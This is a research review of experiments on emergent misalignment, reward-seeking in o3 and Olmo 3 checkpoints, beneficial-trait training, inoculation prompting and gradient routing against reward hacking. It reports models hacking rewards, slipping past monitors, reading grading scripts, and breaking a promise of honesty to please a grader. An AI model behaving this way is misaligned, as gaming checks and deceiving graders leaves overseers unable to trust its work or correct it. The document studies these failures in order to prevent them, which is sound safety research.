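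Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not produce the narrow solution. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. Reducing the bad advice to a twelfth of the data stopped the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

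They succeeded by adding a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. They applied the penalty only to questions outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

Soligo and colleagues compared the efficiency of the two solutions. They had confined all the training to one layer of a 48-layer model, either as a single vector added to the layer's activity or as a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights, trained while the original ones stay fixed). They scaled the trained weights up and down and measured the loss on the medical training data at each norm. The general solution typically reached a lower minimum loss than the narrow one, and at a smaller norm.

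This is the closest test so far of circuit efficiency in an alignment setting, because it compares what two solutions achieve on the same data for a given weight norm, as Varma and colleagues did for grokking. But the norm here covers only the change to a network that had already learned about medicine and bad behaviour, whereas in grokking it covers a whole circuit that training built from random weights. The general solution may need little extra weight because pretraining has already built most of it, so the result doesn't show that general misalignment is simple in itself.

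The general solution also has higher fitness, since its loss is lower even on medical questions. This is surprising, because the narrow solution could in principle answer those questions just as badly. In the discussion of the results, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow solution has to recognise medical questions and sometimes fails. Suppose the general solution always gives the example answer a probability of 90%. The narrow one does the same on 98% of medical questions, but mistakes the other 2% for non-medical ones and gives the example answer a probability of 0.1%. These mistakes raise its average loss to 0.24, compared with 0.11 for the general solution.

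A commenter objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions. Another replied that some questions are borderline, such as one about jaw pain, which could be medical or dental. Nobody has tested this explanation. A simpler one is that the KL penalty adds a second objective to the narrow model's training, which would usually raise its loss on the first. There may be better narrow solutions that this method did not find.

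### When the penalty is removed

Soligo and colleagues also trained models to the narrow solution, then removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data. Both the vector and the adapters went back to the general solution. Like ungrokking, this shows which solution training favours when the other is already in place.

An early lead might have a more lasting effect in ordinary training, which updates all the weights of a deep network, but the experiment doesn't test this. In the growth laws derived earlier, an established circuit can permanently shut out a better but weaker one only if there are at least three layers of trainable weights. A vector has one such layer and a LoRA adapter has two.

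Soligo and colleagues measured stability by mixing random noise into the trained weights, at right angles to them. The loss rose faster for the narrow solution at every noise level. This test is a rough measure of how many weight settings near a solution work about as well. Having many such settings was the third possible advantage of simple solutions, so the general solution had all the advantages the team looked for.

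Using less data could reverse the outcome. Soligo and colleagues sometimes got a narrowly misaligned model without any penalty by repeating a handful of examples many times. This took about 4 different examples for the smallest adapter and 15 to 25 for a larger one. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin. The pattern resembles grokking, where memorising is more efficient below a critical dataset size.

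*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* provides separate evidence that low training loss and broad misalignment go together. It tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one kind of data, and none produced better general alignment with a similar or lower training loss. However, measured misalignment rates depend on the test. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that lengthening the test prompts substantially changed how misaligned two Qwen models appeared, which explains much of the disagreement about whether adding harmless data helps. The one-sixth threshold may therefore not apply to other tests.

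### Measuring reward-seeking

In the medical experiment, one solution fits the training data better. But a reward-seeker and an aligned model may earn exactly the same reward, in which case we can't tell them apart by their behaviour in training.

Whether a model reward hacks also doesn't show whether it seeks reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on its tests but decides not to because a grader would probably notice. This model seeks reward without reward hacking. A simple game-playing agent can also reward hack by exploiting a flaw in its score, without having any concept of reward.

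In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed what a model believes its grader wants, then checked whether its behaviour changed to match. They trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treated a false claim about the grader as true. They did not put the claim in the prompt because a capable model might recognise that as a test.

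Changing a single belief gave misleading results. For example, they had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading documents in which European law required a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. They therefore made the documents set the grader against another authority, and trained a second copy of the model on documents with the two preferences swapped. Their measure is

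log[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − log[R₂/(1 − R₂)]

where R₁ is how often the model does something when the grader wants it and the other authority doesn't, and R₂ is how often it does so when the preferences are reversed. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models had learned to please.

### Reward-seeking in one o3 run

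Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Documents say the grader rewards completing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
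| Documents say the reverse | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

Suppose each attempt is one in which the model does what the grader wants, does what the leadership wants, or ignores both. If the documents do not alter this split, the difference equals the share of attempts in which the model follows the grader minus the share in which it follows the leadership. When it ignores both, it breaks the promise equally often in both conditions, so those attempts cancel out. The difference grew from 16 to 78 points over the run.

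At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its usual level, probably because they mention honesty so often. Since this would affect both conditions, it should matter less for the difference between their rates than for either rate alone.

Tests of coding style gave a similar but less uniform result. Højmark and colleagues used choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 sets of coding tasks. During training, the model generally became more likely to side with the grader over users, leadership or European law. Its preference changed comparatively little when the invented documents set two other authorities against each other, so the late model had not just become more responsive to such documents in general.

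These experiments measure how common a trait is at different points in training, but not its fitness. Reward-seeking may have become more common because reward-seeking attempts earned more reward than others, as selection would require. Or practice on one task may have strengthened the habit on others, as in the argument that varied training favours reward-seeking. The model may also have become better at working out what graders are. Telling these explanations apart would require data on the rewards of reward-seeking and other attempts during the run, which is close to what Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition was designed to analyse.

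A comparison of two versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, gives more direct evidence that training on hacks contributes. The original model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points. A version trained to hack its rewards shifted by an average of 86 points on tasks outside that training.

### The result on Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear.

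*Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code* describes reinforcement learning in which the model wrote a program for each coding problem, and automatic tests of that program determined the reward. The training method was a variant of GRPO, a policy-gradient method. So a test-based reward and a policy gradient are not enough by themselves to produce measurable reward-seeking.

Several differences could explain the result. OpenAI's run was probably much larger and more varied, and its models had more opportunity to learn about their graders. Some intermediate o3 checkpoints often searched for the grading script and read it. Before reinforcement learning, Olmo's developers had also trained it on example answers and then on preferences between answers, which may have given it different starting shares. Or the documents may have changed a smaller model's beliefs less effectively, in which case the method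 could miss reward-seeking that was there.

Reinforcement learning did change another of Olmo's traits, despite the null result. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often the model remarks that someone may be testing it. The rate was about 1% in pretraining, rose when the model learned from example answers, fell sharply in preference training and rose again during reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled it. Noticing a test is different from trying to please a grader, but the two rely on some of the same knowledge. The sharp fall shows that a later stage of training can undo an earlier increase, so a trait's share at the end of one stage may be a poor predictor of its share after the next.

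Olmo models can also become misaligned under other conditions. *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, an open reproduction of work on models that learn to hack, found that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model was among the most misaligned after learning about hacks from synthetic documents. The training environment and the model's prior knowledge may therefore matter more than the model family.

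### Training good behaviour directly

Broad generalisation can also favour aligned behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They compared this model with one that received the same amount of ordinary training. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on 3.

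In another run, the added conversations were all about health, but the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health. For example, its score on coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher means less cheating. In terms of *Physics of RL*, this is evidence that good habits transfer between environments, so varied training could favour honesty as well as reward-seeking.

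The reward caused the change, not the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked. The model trained on beneficial traits refused in 2.7% of everyday conversations, compared with 1.5% for the comparison model. But on questions that neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

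A reward-seeker could produce many of the same scores. If training teaches it that graders reward honesty, it will be honest whenever it expects a grader. Jagadeesh and colleagues partly addressed this with 16 tests based on real user traffic. The model improved on 14 of them, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. This makes it less likely that the model was only responding to tests that looked artificial. A more direct check would be to give the model contrasting beliefs about what its grader rewards, as in the o3 experiments.

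They also trained the model on bad medical advice, a kind of data that produces emergent misalignment. Its score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell by 0.31, compared with 0.35 for a model from before the reinforcement learning. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the earlier model. The model came closer to the narrow solution that Soligo and colleagues had needed a penalty to reach. This fits the idea that earlier training can change which solution later training favours. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning at all, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have had a similar effect.

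In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) attempted an open replication, since OpenAI had not published its training data. They reproduced the main results with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open-weight OpenAI model, after 100 steps of GRPO, each using 16 answers to each of 32 prompts. The model improved on beneficial traits in new domains and on alignment tests, and resisted harmful prompts better. The effects were much weaker in other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough to improve those models, or that newer models had less room for improvement. Similarly, in a population model, a trait that nearly every output already shows has little room to spread, because training has little variation to select from.

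### Changing the starting shares

Barzdukas and colleagues mixed conditional policies before the reinforcement learning, so their experiment is the closest counterpart to Geodesic's simulations of different starting shares. Their models lost all accuracy on one kind of prompt after training on another.

Prompts can change a starting share too. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack coding problems unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. This would fit with the request making a rare strategy more common at the start. In the earlier calculation for GRPO, raising a strategy's starting probability from 0.1% to 10% shortened the wait about twelvefold.

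Transfer also varied between models. After further training on some exploits, GPT-OSS models became much more likely to use new ones, while Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked to hack. A forecast therefore has to account for how far training generalises in a particular model, as well as for starting shares and rewards.

Developers can also try to raise the share of aligned motivations before reinforcement learning begins. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), which Jagadeesh and colleagues cite, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents that explain the reasons for good behaviour. This improved alignment on new tests more than training on examples of good behaviour alone did, and some of the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning.

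### Permission to hack

Inoculation prompting changes the fitness of motivations by adding an instruction during training that permits an otherwise unwanted behaviour. Wichers and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained this way misbehave less once the instruction is removed. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a similar method reduces the misalignment that can follow from reward hacking.

When a model is permitted to hack, a hack rewards a motivation to follow instructions as much as a motivation to cheat. Their starting shares then determine which one prevails, as with other equally rewarded motivations.

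Inoculation can therefore preserve an initial majority of good motivations but can't create one. It also works only if the model treats the permission as limited to training. Højmark and colleagues call inoculation a partial remedy and note that Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found it can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

The prompt may also make hacking more common during training, as EleutherAI's results suggest. That is acceptable if only the motivation behind the hack carries over to deployment, but not if the habit of hacking carries over whether or not hacking is permitted. *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* treats the method as a way to select which motivations a model learns, which is separate from which actions it learns.

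### Confining hacks to removable weights

Penalising the hacks that a monitor detects gives an advantage to those it misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative called GRAFT, which leaves the reward unchanged. When the monitor flags an answer, the update from that answer can change only a separate set of added weights, which the developer removes after training.

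*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports tests on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, in settings where penalties led models to hack without being detected. Removing the added weights reduced or stopped the hacking, while the models kept their improvement on the intended tasks. In a larger test, Qwen3-32B learned from more advanced models' outputs without learning to hack, even though some of those outputs contained hacks. The reinforcement learning experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

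Removing these weights also stops hacks that the monitor missed, which is harder to explain because updates from those hacks can change the main weights. One possibility is that detected and undetected hacks use the same circuits, which then form mostly in the added weights. Another is a useful form of gradient starvation, in which the added weights make hacking so common that further hacks earn little more than the average reward. Suppose, as in Geodesic's example, that a hack earns 1 and a faithful attempt 0.8. If the average reward is 0.2, an undetected hack has an advantage of 0.8. Once the added weights make the model hack 95% of the time, the average is 0.99 and the advantage is only 0.01, so undetected hacks would change the main weights very little.

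The same calculation also predicts that training would then discourage faithful attempts, because they would earn less than average. Yet the models in the experiments did get better at the intended tasks. Perhaps many tasks offered no hack, or the models learned the intended skills before hacking became common. Recording how much each solution relied on the main and the added weights throughout training would show whether the added weights keep the main ones from learning to hack, and whether they also slow the learning of the task.
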